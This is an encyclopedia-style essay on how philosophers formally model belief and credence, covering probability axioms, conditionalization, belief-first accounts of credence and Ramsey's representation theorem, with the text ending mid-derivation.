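# Formal models of belief and credence in the philosophy of mind

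## What beliefs and credences are, and what a model of them is

Formal models of belief are mathematical objects that philosophers use to represent what a person takes to be true and how confident they are of it. The most common is a probability function, which assigns each of a range of claims a number between 0 and 1. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed this way of representing opinion in the 1920s and 1930s, and philosophers have since built theories of evidence, learning and decision on it. Formal epistemologists, who do most of this work, first represent belief or desire mathematically and then look for the laws that hold of it under that representation. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2019), in *The Open Handbook of Formal Epistemology*, compare this procedure to a biologist's modelling of two competing populations.

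Philosophers of mind mostly begin with belief as people ordinarily ascribe it, an attitude that one either has or lacks. In *Full Belief and Loose Speech*, Moss notes that this attitude is hard to connect with the degrees of confidence that formal epistemologists study. Hájek and Lin (2017) observe that traditional epistemologists tend to ask what humans know and believe, whereas Bayesian epistemologists, who work with probabilities, focus on an ideally rational agent. Theorems about such an agent may not apply to humans.

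### Outright belief

In philosophy, to believe something is to take it to be true. This all-or-nothing attitude is called *outright belief* or full belief. Most beliefs are mundane, such as the belief that one has a head, and few are conscious at any moment. Belief is a propositional attitude, meaning a stance towards a proposition, which is roughly what a declarative sentence expresses. Different attitudes can share a proposition, as when one person hopes that it is true and another believes it.

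Belief differs from hope in the role it plays in a person's life. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sydney walks to the fridge, wanting a beer and believing there is some inside. The belief guides action only together with the desire, and Sydney would have stayed on the sofa without a liking for beer. Belief also responds to evidence, so seeing an empty fridge would normally end it. It also supplies premises for reasoning, so Sydney can conclude that nobody needs to go to the shop without first considering how likely it is that there is beer. *Are Credences Different from Beliefs?* (Clarke and Staffel 2022) adds that what people say is usually a reliable guide to what they believe, though Clarke grants that no item on such a list of belief's roles is entirely uncontroversial.

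Philosophers call this pattern of causes and effects the functional role of belief. They disagree about how the role relates to belief itself.

Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of the causal role it plays. Similarly, something is a hard drive because of what it does in a computer, whether it is plastic or steel and whether it uses magnetic tape or lasers, whereas a cube is a cube because of its shape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) lists several causal relations characteristic of belief. For example, looking at a red shirt in good light typically causes the belief that the shirt is red, and believing that an act will bring about something one wants typically causes an intention to do it. The word "typically" allows for a believer who misses an obvious inference on a bad day. Few functionalists describe the role in much more detail than this.

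Interpretivists start from an observer trying to make sense of someone. Daniel Dennett points out that one can predict a person's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to her and expecting her to act rationally on them. If Heddy boards up her windows, stocks up on food and makes certain phone calls, attributing to her the belief that a hurricane may be coming reveals a pattern that a purely physical description would miss. For Dennett, to have beliefs is to embody such patterns. He and Donald Davidson, the other leading interpretivist, accept that two incompatible attributions may fit a person equally well, in which case there may be no fact about which is correct. If interpretivists are right, showing that a mathematical function captures someone's behaviour comes close to showing that she has the attitudes it represents.

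A third group, the representationalists, think that a belief requires something stored in the mind. On Jerry Fodor's version, a person believes that snails are hermaphrodites by having a sentence with that content in an inner "language of thought", ready for use in inference and planning. Fodor is also a functionalist, because he thinks the stored sentence has to play the right role. Representationalists and interpretivists disagree about Rudolfo, an imagined alien who comes to Earth and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. If Rudolfo had no internal representations, an interpretivist could still say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, but a representationalist could not. Representationalists also have to explain how people can have so many beliefs. Anyone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on,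 and nobody stores all of that. Their usual reply is that people hold the extra beliefs implicitly, because they can quickly derive them from what they do store. A similar worry arises for probability functions, which assign numbers to many propositions that the person has never considered.

### Credence

Titelbaum, in *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, describes a physicist who believes that nuclear fusion is a viable energy source and that her car will stop when she presses the brake. She bets her life on the brakes every time she drives to work, but she would not bet it on fusion. Later she reads about new difficulties in reactor design. She still believes that fusion is viable, but the news has surely changed her attitude somewhat. A theorist limited to belief, disbelief and suspended judgement cannot describe either difference. It is natural to say that she is more confident of her brakes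 than of fusion, and less confident of fusion than she was before the news.

A *credence* is a degree of confidence in a proposition. Theorists usually represent it by a number, where 1 stands for certainty that the proposition is true, 0 for certainty that it is false, and 0.5 for regarding it as equally likely to be true or false. In *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, Jackson reports a credence of about 0.8 in going to the gym later in the day and about 0.9999 in the sun rising the next day.

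Titelbaum uses numbers because the size of a difference in confidence can matter, and "more confident than" gives only the order. Suppose you must accept or refuse a job before a better university has chosen between you and one other candidate. A friend there tells you she is more confident in your chances than in your rival's. You would want to know whether she puts them at 51 to 49 or 90 to 10.

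The nature of credence is less clear than the nature of belief. Jackson notes that philosophers have mostly not yet extended functionalism or representationalism from belief to credence. Many early authors also left unclear whether they were describing real people or only building a tool for modelling ideally rational ones.

### Possibilities, numbers and one update

The usual model begins with a set of possibilities, exactly one of which is actual. A proposition is then the set of possibilities in which it is true. A possibility need not be a complete history of the universe; as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* explains, it has to settle only the features that matter in the context. Suppose Sydney has not yet looked in the fridge and wonders whether a flatmate went shopping. The brand of beer can stay out of it. Two questions with two answers each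 give four possibilities:

| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after learning that the flatmate shopped |
|---|---|---|
| Flatmate shopped, beer in the fridge | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Flatmate shopped, no beer | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Flatmate did not shop, beer in the fridge | 0.20 | 0 |
| Flatmate did not shop, no beer | 0.40 | 0 |

The proposition that there is beer is the set containing the two beer rows. A *credence function*, written c, assigns a number to this proposition and to every other set of rows. It is a probability function if it satisfies three axioms, which Andrei Kolmogorov set out in 1933:

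- Non-negativity: c(A) ≥ 0 for every proposition A.
- Normality: c(A) = 1 if A is true in every possibility.
- Additivity: c(A or B) = c(A) + c(B) if A and B cannot both be true.

By additivity, Sydney's initial credence in beer is 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50, and the credence that the flatmate shopped is 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40. The credence that at least one of these is true is the sum of three rows, 0.60. Adding 0.50 and 0.40 would wrongly give 0.90, because it would count the top row, where both are true, twice.

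Sydney can also ask how likely the beer is on the supposition that the flatmate shopped. This is a conditional probability, which the ratio formula gives:

c(A | B) = c(A and B) / c(B), where c(B) > 0.

Here the conditional credence is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. In a chapter in Pettigrew and Weisberg, Titelbaum distinguishes two readings of the formula, both of which give the same arithmetic. On the first, the formula is an account of what a conditional credence is. On the second, a conditional credence is an attitude in its own right, which a rational person keeps in line with their other credences.

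Now the flatmate sends a message that settles that the shopping took place. *Conditionalization* is the rule that on learning E, and nothing beyond E, a person's new credence in any proposition A should equal the old credence in A given E:

c_new(A) = c_old(A | E).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the rule into steps. Sydney first assigns zero to the rows that the evidence rules out. The surviving rows add up to only 0.40, so Sydney multiplies each by 2.5 to bring the total back to 1, then recalculates the credence in every proposition from the new rows. Credence in beer rises from 0.50 to 0.75. The multiplication preserves ratios, so Sydney is still three times as confident of the top row as of the one below it. This has some intuitive appeal, since the message is true in both rows and gives Sydney no reason to favour either. The proviso about learning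 nothing beyond E is important because if the message had also mentioned crisps, E would have to include that, and the answer might change.

### State, function and norm

Sydney's confidence is a mental state, and the column of numbers is a function that represents it. The requirement that Sydney's confidence fit the axioms is a norm. If it holds, it holds whether or not Sydney complies. Writers often use "credence" for both the state and the function, and Staffel traces much confusion to the failure to distinguish what a mental state does for us from how a theory represents it.

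A common objection to numerical credences is that people do not have numbers in their heads. Titelbaum compares this to refusing to measure the temperature of a gas because its molecules carry no numbers. Staffel agrees, and the reply seems right, but it leaves open whether a person's confidence has enough structure for numbers to represent it. Titelbaum says that the Beatles were better than the Monkees, but not by any numerical amount, and some differences in confidence may also have no numerical size.

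*Probabilism* is the claim that rational credences obey the probability axioms. According to Jackson, early theorists commonly treated credences as obeying the axioms by definition, while most philosophers now allow that a person's credences can violate them. The two views therefore differ on whether a person's credences can violate this elementary theorem: if A entails B, then c(B) ≥ c(A) for every probability function c. The proof needs only additivity and non-negativity. B consists of A together with any other possibilities B contains, so the credence in B is the credence in A plus the credence in those other possibilities, which cannot be less than zero.

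In January 2014 the writer Amos Barshad predicted that a new Wu-Tang Clan album would come out that year and that it would be incredible. Titelbaum quotes him as adding that he was "illogically more sure" of the second prediction. The album could be incredible only if it came out, so a probability function cannot assign the second prediction a higher probability than the first. If Barshad meant what he said, no probability function represents his confidence accurately, and a defender of probabilism will say that he was irrational. His confidence does not refute this theorem, which is about probability functions rather than people's actual confidence.

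Bayes' theorem, the best-known result in the field, has the same standing. It gives the probability of a hypothesis H on evidence E:

c(H | E) = c(E | H) × c(H) / c(E).

Bayes' theorem follows from the ratio formula in a line or two, and critics of Bayesian methods accept it. They dispute whether people, and scientists in particular, should revise their opinions by conditionalization. Conditionalization is a norm, so it needs a different sort of defence from a theorem.

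### The question about theorems

Can a theorem about credence functions teach us anything about belief, and what must we settle without it? The older method for studying belief is conceptual analysis, which says what a concept involves by examining its role, its connections with other concepts and our judgements about cases. The stock example is knowledge, traditionally analysed as justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier challenged this analysis using judgements about cases, without any mathematics. In one case, Smith has excellent evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. His belief is justified and true, but he seems not to know it, because he was right by luck.

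To get a conclusion about belief from the theorem on entailment, we have to add a premise linking belief to credence. One such premise is the Lockean thesis, which says that believing a proposition is having a credence in it above some threshold. It then follows that anyone whose credences obey the axioms, and who believes A, also believes whatever A by itself entails. The derivation is valid, but its conclusion about belief depends on the Lockean thesis, which the axioms neither support nor rule out. To assess the thesis, we have to go back to what belief does and ask, for instance, whether being very confident about the beer is enough for treating the matter as settled.

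The choice of possibilities matters too. If propositions are sets of possibilities, all mathematical truths are the same proposition, because they are true in every possibility. A person who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 is then automatically certain that the cosine of 0 is 1. This result is an artefact of how the model is built, not a fact about people. Those who accept it treat it as an idealisation, a deliberate simplification of the thing modelled.

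Some philosophers would replace the ordinary concept of belief with the model. Richard Jeffrey wrote that Ramsey had "sucked the marrow" out of the ordinary notion, and Jeffrey was content to do without the rest. (Explication is a milder proposal, in which a more exact concept takes over the purposes of a vague one.) In *Full Belief*, Kyburg considers giving every statement a probability and recognising no full belief, but raises the difficulty that conditionalization requires evidence to have probability 1, which this view reserves for a priori truths. Jeffrey's more general updating rule avoids this difficulty by letting experience shift credences without making anything certain. The rule doesn't resolve a different worry, based on Staffel's argument that treating something as true and treating it as uncertain are mutually exclusive roles, since people seem to do both. Someone who drops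 outright belief from the theory still has to explain what Sydney is doing when Sydney reasons from the beer as a settled fact.

The view at the other extreme is that the model adds nothing, because it either repeats in symbols what analysis has already found or attributes to people a precision they lack. Richard Holton and Terence Horgan, for example, deny that people have credences with exact values. Pettigrew and Weisberg quote Saul Kripke at the front of their handbook: "There is no mathematical substitute for philosophy." That is true, but it does not follow that mathematics adds nothing. Titelbaum gives the example of Bob, who is certain that Q is true if P is, and who is twice as confident of P as of its negation. The axioms imply that Bob's credence that Q is false can be at most 1/3, which few people would see by reflecting on the concept of confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia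 of Philosophy makes the stronger point that stating several attractive principles precisely sometimes leads to a proof that they cannot all be true. It also warns that a formalism can make some questions impossible to express, and that people who work inside it may come to dismiss those questions as uninteresting. One such question is which mental state the function c stands for, since the axioms are the same whatever the answer.

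## Deciding which mental state the model represents

Formal work on confidence often starts from a question that can be asked without mathematics. One example, from Carl Hempel, is whether seeing a red shoe should make anyone more confident that all ravens are black. It seems that it shouldn't. But "all ravens are black" is equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", and a red shoe is an instance of that generalisation. If instances support generalisations, and whatever supports a claim also supports its equivalents, then the shoe supports the claim about ravens. Pettigrew (2020), in *Formal Methods*, goes through a solution that began with the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson-Lindenbaum and uses it to illustrate each stage of formal work.

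### From a question to a theorem and back

The solution starts from the principle that evidence E supports a hypothesis H when c(H | E) is greater than c(H). To apply this, suppose you are about to see an object that may or may not be a raven and may or may not be black. There are four kinds of object you might see, and c assigns a credence to each. By Bayes' theorem, seeing an object of kind E multiplies your credence in H by c(E | H) / c(E).

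To fill in c(E | H) we need assumptions. If all ravens are black, you cannot see a non-black one. The usual solution adds that supposing H makes no difference to how likely you are to see a raven, or to how likely you are to see something that isn't black. Here are some invented figures that respect these assumptions and make ravens rare:

| What you see | Credence | Credence supposing H | Effect on credence in H |
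|---|---|---|---|
| Black raven | 0.008 | 0.010 | × 1.25 |
| Non-black raven | 0.002 | 0 | × 0 |
| Black thing, not a raven | 0.290 | 0.288 | × 0.993 |
| Non-black thing, not a raven | 0.700 | 0.702 | × 1.003 |

So a red shoe does support the hypothesis, but far less than a black raven does, which may be why it seems not to support it at all. The table also has an unwelcome implication, that a black shoe lowers your credence that all ravens are black. Susanna Rinard avoided this in 2014 by assuming instead that supposing H leaves your credences in the two kinds of non-raven at 0.290 and 0.700. Black ravens then support the hypothesis as much as before, and shoes of any colour don't change your credence in it. Her version gives up the principle that instances always support generalisations.

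Only the division in the last column needs no judgement about evidence. Someone had to decide that support is a rise in credence, that supposing H leaves certain other credences unchanged, and that the result about black shoes was bad enough to justify new assumptions. Someone also has to decide what c represents, because the arithmetic is the same whether it is one person's confidence or the degree to which the evidence supports each claim, whoever is considering it. If c is one person's confidence, another person with different credences might respond differently to the same shoe.

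### What formalising is for

Pettigrew gives several reasons for translating claims into formal terms. One is that translation can expose an ambiguity, as it did when David Lewis examined Anselm's argument for the existence of God. One premise of the argument is that something exists in the understanding than which nothing greater is possible. Lewis restated this in terms of possible worlds and found two readings. On the first, some conceivable being, as it is in the actual world, is as great as anything could be. The argument is then valid, but there is little reason to accept the premise. On the second, some conceivable being, as it is in the world where it is greatest, is as great as anything could be. That premise is more plausible, but the conclusion no longer follows.

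A proof can also show that something is possible when an argument has assumed it is not. Plato compares the state to a ship and assumes that an expert will always steer it better than the crew. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet imagined voters who answer a yes-or-no question independently, each more likely to be right than wrong. In Pettigrew's illustration, each voter has a 53% chance of being right. Among 500 such voters, the majority is right almost 90% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% as the group grows. Real crews may be less reliable and less independent than this, but the result still shows that a crew can do better than an expert, which Plato assumed was impossible.

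Timothy Williamson and Hannes Leitgeb have defended formal methods by comparing philosophy with the sciences. Leitgeb values mathematics for making philosophical theories exact enough to have definite consequences. Williamson argues that philosophers can make progress by building better models, as biologists and economists do, without finding laws that hold in every case. A single counterexample refutes an analysis of knowledge, whereas a model that gets some cases wrong may still be the best available. This seems right, but it makes it more important to decide which mental state a model represents. If we accept inaccurate models, we need an independent way of saying what each is a model of, because otherwise we cannot tell a rough model of belief from a good model of something else.

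### Explication and changing the subject

Hosiasson-Lindenbaum replaced the loose notion of support with an exact one, a rise in credence. Rudolf Carnap called this kind of replacement explication, and set out its requirements in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most uses. It should also have exact rules, be fruitful enough to let us state many general laws, and be as simple as the other requirements allow. A concept can be less similar to the old one if that makes it more fruitful. For example, zoologists adopted a concept of fish that excludes whales because they could make more generalizations about the narrower class. Another of Carnap's examples is the move from "warm" to "warmer" to temperature, which resembles the move from belief to greater confidence to credence.

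Because the old concept is inexact, Carnap thought it made little sense to ask whether an explication is correct, and asked instead whether it is satisfactory. But he insisted on first explaining informally, with examples, which concept the explication was meant to replace. He thought "probability" had two ordinary meanings, support by evidence and long-run frequency, and that many disputes about probability came from confusing them.

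P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that explication changes the subject, because someone puzzled by an ordinary concept wants to understand that concept. He compared offering a scientific substitute to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that the human heart is a mystery. Similarly, if a woman wonders whether she really believes that her marriage will last, telling her that her credence is 0.8 does not answer her question.

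Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocket knife, useful for many jobs, but that a specialised tool is better for some. That is true, but Strawson had not denied it. W. V. Quine's stronger reply was that we can work out which functions make a vague expression worth having, find something exact that performs them, and drop any puzzles that depended on its other functions. This succeeds only if the puzzle did depend on those other functions, and the woman's question about her marriage doesn't obviously depend on them. Patrick Maher's reply, which seems the best, is that reasoning with the exact concept can lead us to a conclusion that we then recognise as true of the ordinary one. The proof that Bob's credence that Q is false can be at most 1/3 is an example, because anyone who follows it can restate its point in terms of how sure Bob should be. But if we accept this reply, we grant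 Strawson that we must still test the conclusion against the ordinary concept.

Credence may itself be an explication. In his exchange with Staffel, Clarke argues that Ramsey and de Finetti introduced it as a technical generalisation of belief. He illustrates this with an imaginary country, Freedonia, whose reformers notice that marriage combines cohabitation, shared income, inheritance and much else, some of which comes in degrees. They create a graded relation, "matrimony", with traditional marriage as its highest degree. Freedonians still dispute how old common-law marriages fit into the new scheme. Strawson would press this sort of question, and more legislation about degrees would not by itself answer it.

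### Is the degree in the attitude or in what is believed?

Suppose Sydney is highly confident that it will rain. On the standard Bayesian view, Sydney has a strong attitude towards the proposition that it will rain, and a less confident person has a weaker attitude towards the same proposition. On the belief-first view, Sydney has an outright belief that rain is very likely, so the degree is part of what Sydney believes.

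In *Credence*, Moon and Jackson (2020) give one of the few extended defences of the belief-first view, which Moon holds but Jackson, a dualist, does not. They propose that to have a certain credence in p just is to believe Mp, where M stands for a phrase of matching strength, such as "probably", "it might be that" or "it's 0.3 likely that". Some philosophers reject this identity. They agree that the credence and the belief always go together, but think that "it will probably rain" expresses a credence and does not state a proposition that could be believed in the ordinary way.

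David Christensen argued that no meaning of "probability" would suit the view that credences are beliefs about probability. If it means the person's own confidence, the view is circular, because it turns credences into beliefs about credences. If it means frequency, the view gets the subject matter wrong, because someone can have a credence of 0.4 that Jocko cheated on a test without thinking about how often people like Jocko cheat. Moon and Jackson answer that the word has a third, ordinary meaning. For example, when Fred says, before doing the multiplication, that it is very unlikely but possible that 567 × 123 = 69,741, he is reporting neither a frequency nor his own state of mind.

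In *Belief about Probability*, Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024) call this evidential probability, the degree to which evidence supports a claim. Suppose someone has tossed a fair coin to decide whether the next coin will have two heads or two tails. The objective chance that the next toss lands heads is already 0 or 1, and people's credences could be anything, but the evidential probability is 1/2. So the belief that it is 1/2 is not a belief about anyone's credence, and Christensen's circle does not arise. One might worry that the circle returns if we explain evidential probability as the credence an ideally rational person would have. Moon and Jackson reply that a person can have a concept without having the concepts used to analyze it. A child can think that Sally might be at home without thinking about ideal reasoners. Buchanan and Dogramaci use the link with ideally rational credence to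 help identify evidential probability, not to define it. These replies explain why a believer doesn't need the concept of credence, but they don't yet show that a theorist could explain evidential probability without it.

The positive case draws on how people talk. If you tell someone that it is likely to rain, you tell them something different from the claim that it will rain, rather than telling them the same thing to a lesser degree. They can believe what you said, so Buchanan and Dogramaci conclude that the likelihood belongs to the content of the belief as well. They also offer a simple explanation of probabilism. It is irrational to think that rain is likely and that rain or snow is less likely, because the two beliefs cannot both be true. On the standard view, the contents are only that it will rain and that it will rain or snow, which are consistent, so its defenders need another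 explanation of why the combination is irrational.

In *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, Lennertz (2025) is sympathetic to the belief-first approach but notes that it works only if the ordinary concept of likelihood has the structure of mathematical probability. Showing this might take the kind of argument that the standard view already needs.

### Whose evidence?

Evidential probability depends on evidence, and people have different evidence. The numbers in Sydney's table about the beer can be read as evidential probabilities. Before the flatmate's message arrives, Sydney's credence in beer is 0.50, while a neighbour who already knows that the flatmate went shopping has a credence of 0.75. Moon and Jackson specify in a footnote that the belief concerns the believer's own evidence. Sydney then believes that beer has probability 0.50 on Sydney's evidence, and the neighbour believes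 that it has probability 0.75 on the neighbour's. Both are right, so they do not disagree, even though their different credences suggest that they do.

Buchanan and Dogramaci recover it with a form of relativism taken from John MacFarlane. They start from a distinction between what a belief is about and what its truth depends on. Two children in different time zones can both believe that it is noon, and only one of them be right, though neither has any thoughts about time zones. In the same way, a belief that beer is 50% likely depends on evidence for its truth without being about evidence. It is true or false relative to a pair ⟨w, i⟩. Here w supplies the probabilities that claims have before any evidence, and i is a body of evidence:

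"The probability of p is x" is true at ⟨w, i⟩ if and only if w, updated on i, assigns probability x to p.

No pair makes both 0.50 and 0.75 the correct probability for the beer, so Sydney and the neighbour believe incompatible things. Under a further rule, each person assesses everyone's probability claims by their own present evidence. So once Sydney reads the message, Sydney should call the earlier belief false, even though it was rational at the time.

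This does restore a conflict between the contents. It also requires that a given claim have at most one evidential probability on given evidence, and neither party is in error by the rule that governs their assessments. Whether that conflict is enough for real disagreement depends on what one thinks disagreement is, which the probability axioms don't settle.

### Confidence without a matching belief

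Several objections describe someone who has a credence but lacks the corresponding belief about probability. Jackson (2021), in *Why Credences Are Not Beliefs*, imagines Sally's mother listening to a convoluted report of who said, knows and believes what in a quarrel. She can barely understand it but is moderately confident that it is true. Adding "probably" to the report may make it too complex for her to grasp, and therefore to believe. Buchanan and Dogramaci reply that we would ordinarily report her credence by saying she thinks there is a fair chance the story is true, which attributes to her the belief Jackson says she lacks.

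Lennertz takes up a case from Jason Konek. Amy knows that her package arrived if and only if the last digit of a certain prime number, 2 to the power 82,589,933 minus 1, is 1 or 3. She knows that large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and she hasn't done the calculation. Her credence that the package arrived is 0.5. But she also knows that her evidence settles the matter, so she thinks that the evidential probability is either 0 or 1. (It is 1. Powers of 2 end in 2, 4, 8 and 6 in rotation, and this one ends in 2, so the prime ends in 1.)

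Moon and Jackson respond to such cases by saying that a person's total evidence includes the fact that they can't tell what the rest of it supports, and that the total may well support 0.5. This fits what they say about Fred's multiplication. But in the usual model every mathematical truth has probability 1, whatever the evidence. If the likelihood Amy has in mind can be 0.5 for a question of arithmetic, either it does not obey the axioms as the usual model applies them, or the model must include possibilities in which arithmetic is different. Either way, it becomes harder to explain probabilism by appeal to inconsistent contents.

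Lennertz himself replies that Amy *accepts* that the probability is 0.5 without believing it. To accept something in this sense is to rely on it for the purposes of some inquiry. For example, Zelda's careful calculations of a tip keep coming out at either $45 or $55, so she finally accepts $50 and divides the bill, knowing that $50 is wrong. Lennertz says we can either count Amy's acceptance as a credence, so that some credences are not beliefs, or say that only beliefs about probability are credences and that Amy merely acts as if she had a credence. He suspects there may be reason to prefer the second option. That option saves the theory, but it denies a credence to someone who bets, plans and asks her neighbour for help exactly as a person with a credence of 0.5 would.

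Schwarz's *Are credences beliefs about probability?* (2026) describes a person who accepts bets on p and says they are confident of p, but judges p improbable on their evidence and on any other relevant evidence. Schwarz thinks such a person can be rational, but his objection depends only on the description making sense. Carnap thought that credence *ought* to match evidential support, and Ramsey and de Finetti did not. According to Schwarz, no Bayesian on either side thought that credence matched evidential support by definition.

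Buchanan and Dogramaci have a partial answer, because they distinguish the belief that p is likely from the belief that p is likely on evidence e. The first leads directly to action, while the second is a judgment about what e supports. They can therefore say that Schwarz's person holds two beliefs that ought to match but don't. But they can't leave open whether this person has made a mistake. By their rule, anyone who knows what their evidence is should reject a probability that doesn't match it, so the person must count their own credence as false. Ramsey and Carnap disagreed about whether evidential support constrains credence at all, and an account of what credence is should not settle that disagreement.

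As a repair, Schwarz suggests dropping the reference to evidence and letting "the probability of p is x" be true relative to a probability function. He is willing to grant that we can then translate talk of credence into talk of belief. But ordinary beliefs represent the world as being a certain way, and the belief that the probability of p is x, understood like this, does not. If we can explain what it is to have such a belief only by talking about credences, we haven't reduced credence to belief, and the worry about circularity returns. Schwarz adds that standard decision theory explains action by credences and desires alone. If credences are beliefs about probability, none of our other beliefs help explain what we do.

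Schwarz also thinks the wider debate about whether belief reduces to credence, or credence to belief, is confused. Nobody asks how graded desires relate to ungraded ones, because every desire has some strength. Only the word "desire" is ungraded, and we can ask how that word relates to the graded state. Schwarz thinks the same may be true of belief. The parallel is a useful warning against inferring two states from two words, but it does not show that there is only one state. Staffel distinguished belief from credence because treating something as settled is different from treating it as uncertain, and desire has no obvious counterpart to that difference.

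### Confidence as a feeling

*Doxastic Gradualism Without Credences* (*Inquiry*, 2025) proposes doing away with credences altogether. It treats confidence as a feeling about one's own thinking rather than an attitude towards a proposition. Such feelings come in degrees and, together with outright beliefs about probabilities, are meant to explain why belief seems to come in degrees too.

We have some independent reason to keep the feeling separate. According to *Some Worries About the Probability Account of the Feelings of (Un)Certainty*, people's feelings of certainty vary in ways that their estimates of probability do not. If so, one number cannot represent both. *I hear you feel confident* offers a different kind of evidence, which is that when we track other people's minds, we seem to treat their credences as something like emotions and their beliefs as bare representations. But this evidence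 is about how observers represent credences, and observers could be wrong about what credences are.

The main difficulty with identifying confidence with a feeling is that, as Ramsey pointed out, people often have practically no feeling about the things they believe most strongly, because they take them for granted. Titelbaum's physicist stakes her life on her brakes without feeling much about them. Someone who identifies confidence with a feeling must either deny that the physicist is confident or explain her driving by some other state. A belief that the brakes are very likely to work could explain it, but then the belief, rather than the feeling, explains what credence was supposed to explain.

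### One calculus, several mental states

All these theorists can write c(beer) = 0.50 for Sydney. They would mean different things by it.

| View | What the 0.50 represents |
|---|---|
| Standard view | An attitude of middling strength towards the proposition that there is beer |
| Moon and Jackson | An outright belief that beer is 50% likely, given Sydney's evidence |
| Buchanan and Dogramaci | An outright belief that beer is 50% likely, true or false relative to a body of evidence |
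| Lennertz, if acceptances count | A belief, or a working assumption, that beer is 50% likely |
| *Doxastic Gradualism Without Credences* | At most an outright belief about probability, since confidence is a separate feeling |

The views on every row allow the same calculations. If p has probability 0.75, q has probability 0.90 and the two are independent, then p and q together have probability 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675. Moon and Jackson use this example to show that beliefs about likelihood can do what credences do. It does show that, but the calculation gives no reason to prefer their view. Betting behavior doesn't distinguish the views either. A person who will pay up to $7 for a bet that returns $10 if p is true may have an attitude of strength 0.7 or a belief that p is 70% likely. Staffel suspects that at this point the choice between putting the probability in the attitude and putting it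 in the content may be only a choice of notation. That is plausible if the aim is a theory of rational betting, but less plausible if the aim is to find out whether Sally's mother can be confident of something she can barely understand.

Mathematics does constrain a view once its defenders say more about the contents. Buchanan and Dogramaci take a conditional credence in q given p to be a belief that if p, then q has a certain probability. Suppose Arshile has two children, at least one of whom is a girl. If the older is a girl, the probability that both are girls is 1/2. If the younger is a girl, it is also 1/2. At least one of these cases must hold, so reasoning by cases gives 1/2, but the correct answer is 1/3. Buchanan and Dogramaci therefore have to reject reasoning by cases for such beliefs. They reply that everyone has to reject it here, because the argument is stated in ordinary English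 and the problem arises whatever credences are.

### Signs that the target has changed

A writer can begin with one mental state and finish with another without any error in the proof, because the symbols stay the same. The change would show in the prose before and after the proof. Williamson (2020) warns that "degree of belief" can mean more than one thing. One test is to replace the phrase throughout with the description that introduced it, such as "how far she is prepared to act on it", and see whether the argument still seems to support the conclusion.

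A change in the kind of evidence is another sign. Clarke complains that philosophers slide from credence, which Ramsey and de Finetti tied to choices, to the confidence that people feel. Buchanan and Dogramaci may be doing this when they object that the standard view makes it mysterious why we can't introspect our exact credences. They contrast credences with pains, whose intensity we can sense. But if a credence is a disposition to choose, there is little reason to expect people to feel its exact value.

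Theorists sometimes respond to a counterexample by narrowing the range of states their model is meant to represent. Moon and Jackson consider bees that visit a place where they find nectar nine times in ten before one where they find it five times in ten. The bees presumably lack the concept of probability, so Moon and Jackson suggest that mechanisms below the level of the whole animal explain the behaviour, and that the bees have no credences. They may be right, but if such choices are evidence of credence in people, Moon and Jackson need a reason, independent of the belief-first view, for treating bees differently. Lennertz's second option raises the same question about Amy.

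The last kind of change is from what a person ought to think to what they do think. A writer who defends the axioms as a norm and then uses them to work out Sydney's actual credence in beer has assumed that Sydney is rational.

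## Working out what the numbers measure

If we can't assume that Sydney is rational, we need some other way of getting a number from Sydney's state of mind. Measuring length is a useful comparison. Rods stand in relations that don't involve numbers, such as one rod being at least as long as another, or two rods laid end to end matching a third. We give longer rods larger numbers, and we give two rods laid end to end the sum of their separate numbers. We can then learn about the rods by doing arithmetic.

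In *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, Elliott (2024) distinguishes two ways of doing the same for belief. One starts from relations between states of confidence, such as being more confident of one thing than of another. The other starts from how confidence and desire together produce preferences. Elliott prefers the second, which goes back to Ramsey. Both depend on a *representation theorem*, a proof that any comparisons or preferences meeting certain conditions can be represented by numbers of a certain kind. Both are meant to explain what would make 0.75 the right number for Sydney, not to provide a practical procedure for discovering it.

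### Ramsey's method

If Sydney turns down a bet, the reason may be doubt about winning or lack of interest in the prize. Ramsey's problem, in "Truth and Probability" (1926), was to separate the two using preferences alone. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, reconstructs the solution in four steps. All of them concern gambles of the form "X if P, Y if not", and all assume that people value such a gamble at the average of its outcomes, weighted by their credences:

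des(X if P, Y if not) = c(P) × des(X) + (1 − c(P)) × des(Y).

Here des(X) is how much the person wants X, and how much they want X or Y must not depend on whether P is true. Ramsey thought this theory of choice was only roughly true, but close enough to be useful.

One step is to find a proposition that the person believes to degree one half. It has to be *ethically neutral*, meaning that whether it is true makes no difference to how much the person wants anything else. "There is beer in the fridge" is not neutral for Sydney, who wants beer, but "the coin will land heads" usually is. Suppose Sydney would rather have a festival ticket than a pair of socks, but is indifferent between "festival if heads, socks if tails" and "socks if heads, festival if tails". If Sydney were more confident of one outcome, the gamble that gives the festival ticket on that outcome would be more attractive. So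 Sydney's credence in heads is 0.5.

Suppose Sydney is also indifferent between "A if heads, D if tails" and "B if heads, C if tails". Since each outcome has a weight of one half, des(A) + des(D) = des(B) + des(C), so the gap in desirability between A and B equals the gap between C and D.

To build a scale, we give the festival ticket the value 1 and the socks the value 0. We then look for something Sydney wants exactly as much as a coin gamble between them. If that is a concert ticket, it gets 0.5. A dinner that Sydney values halfway between the concert and the festival gets 0.75, and a cinema ticket halfway between the socks and the concert gets 0.25. We can keep halving to make the scale as fine as we like.

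**Read off credences in other propositions.** Let P be the proposition that the next person to pass the window will be wearing a hat. Suppose Sydney is indifferent between the dinner and the gamble "festival if P, socks if not". Rearranging the formula gives

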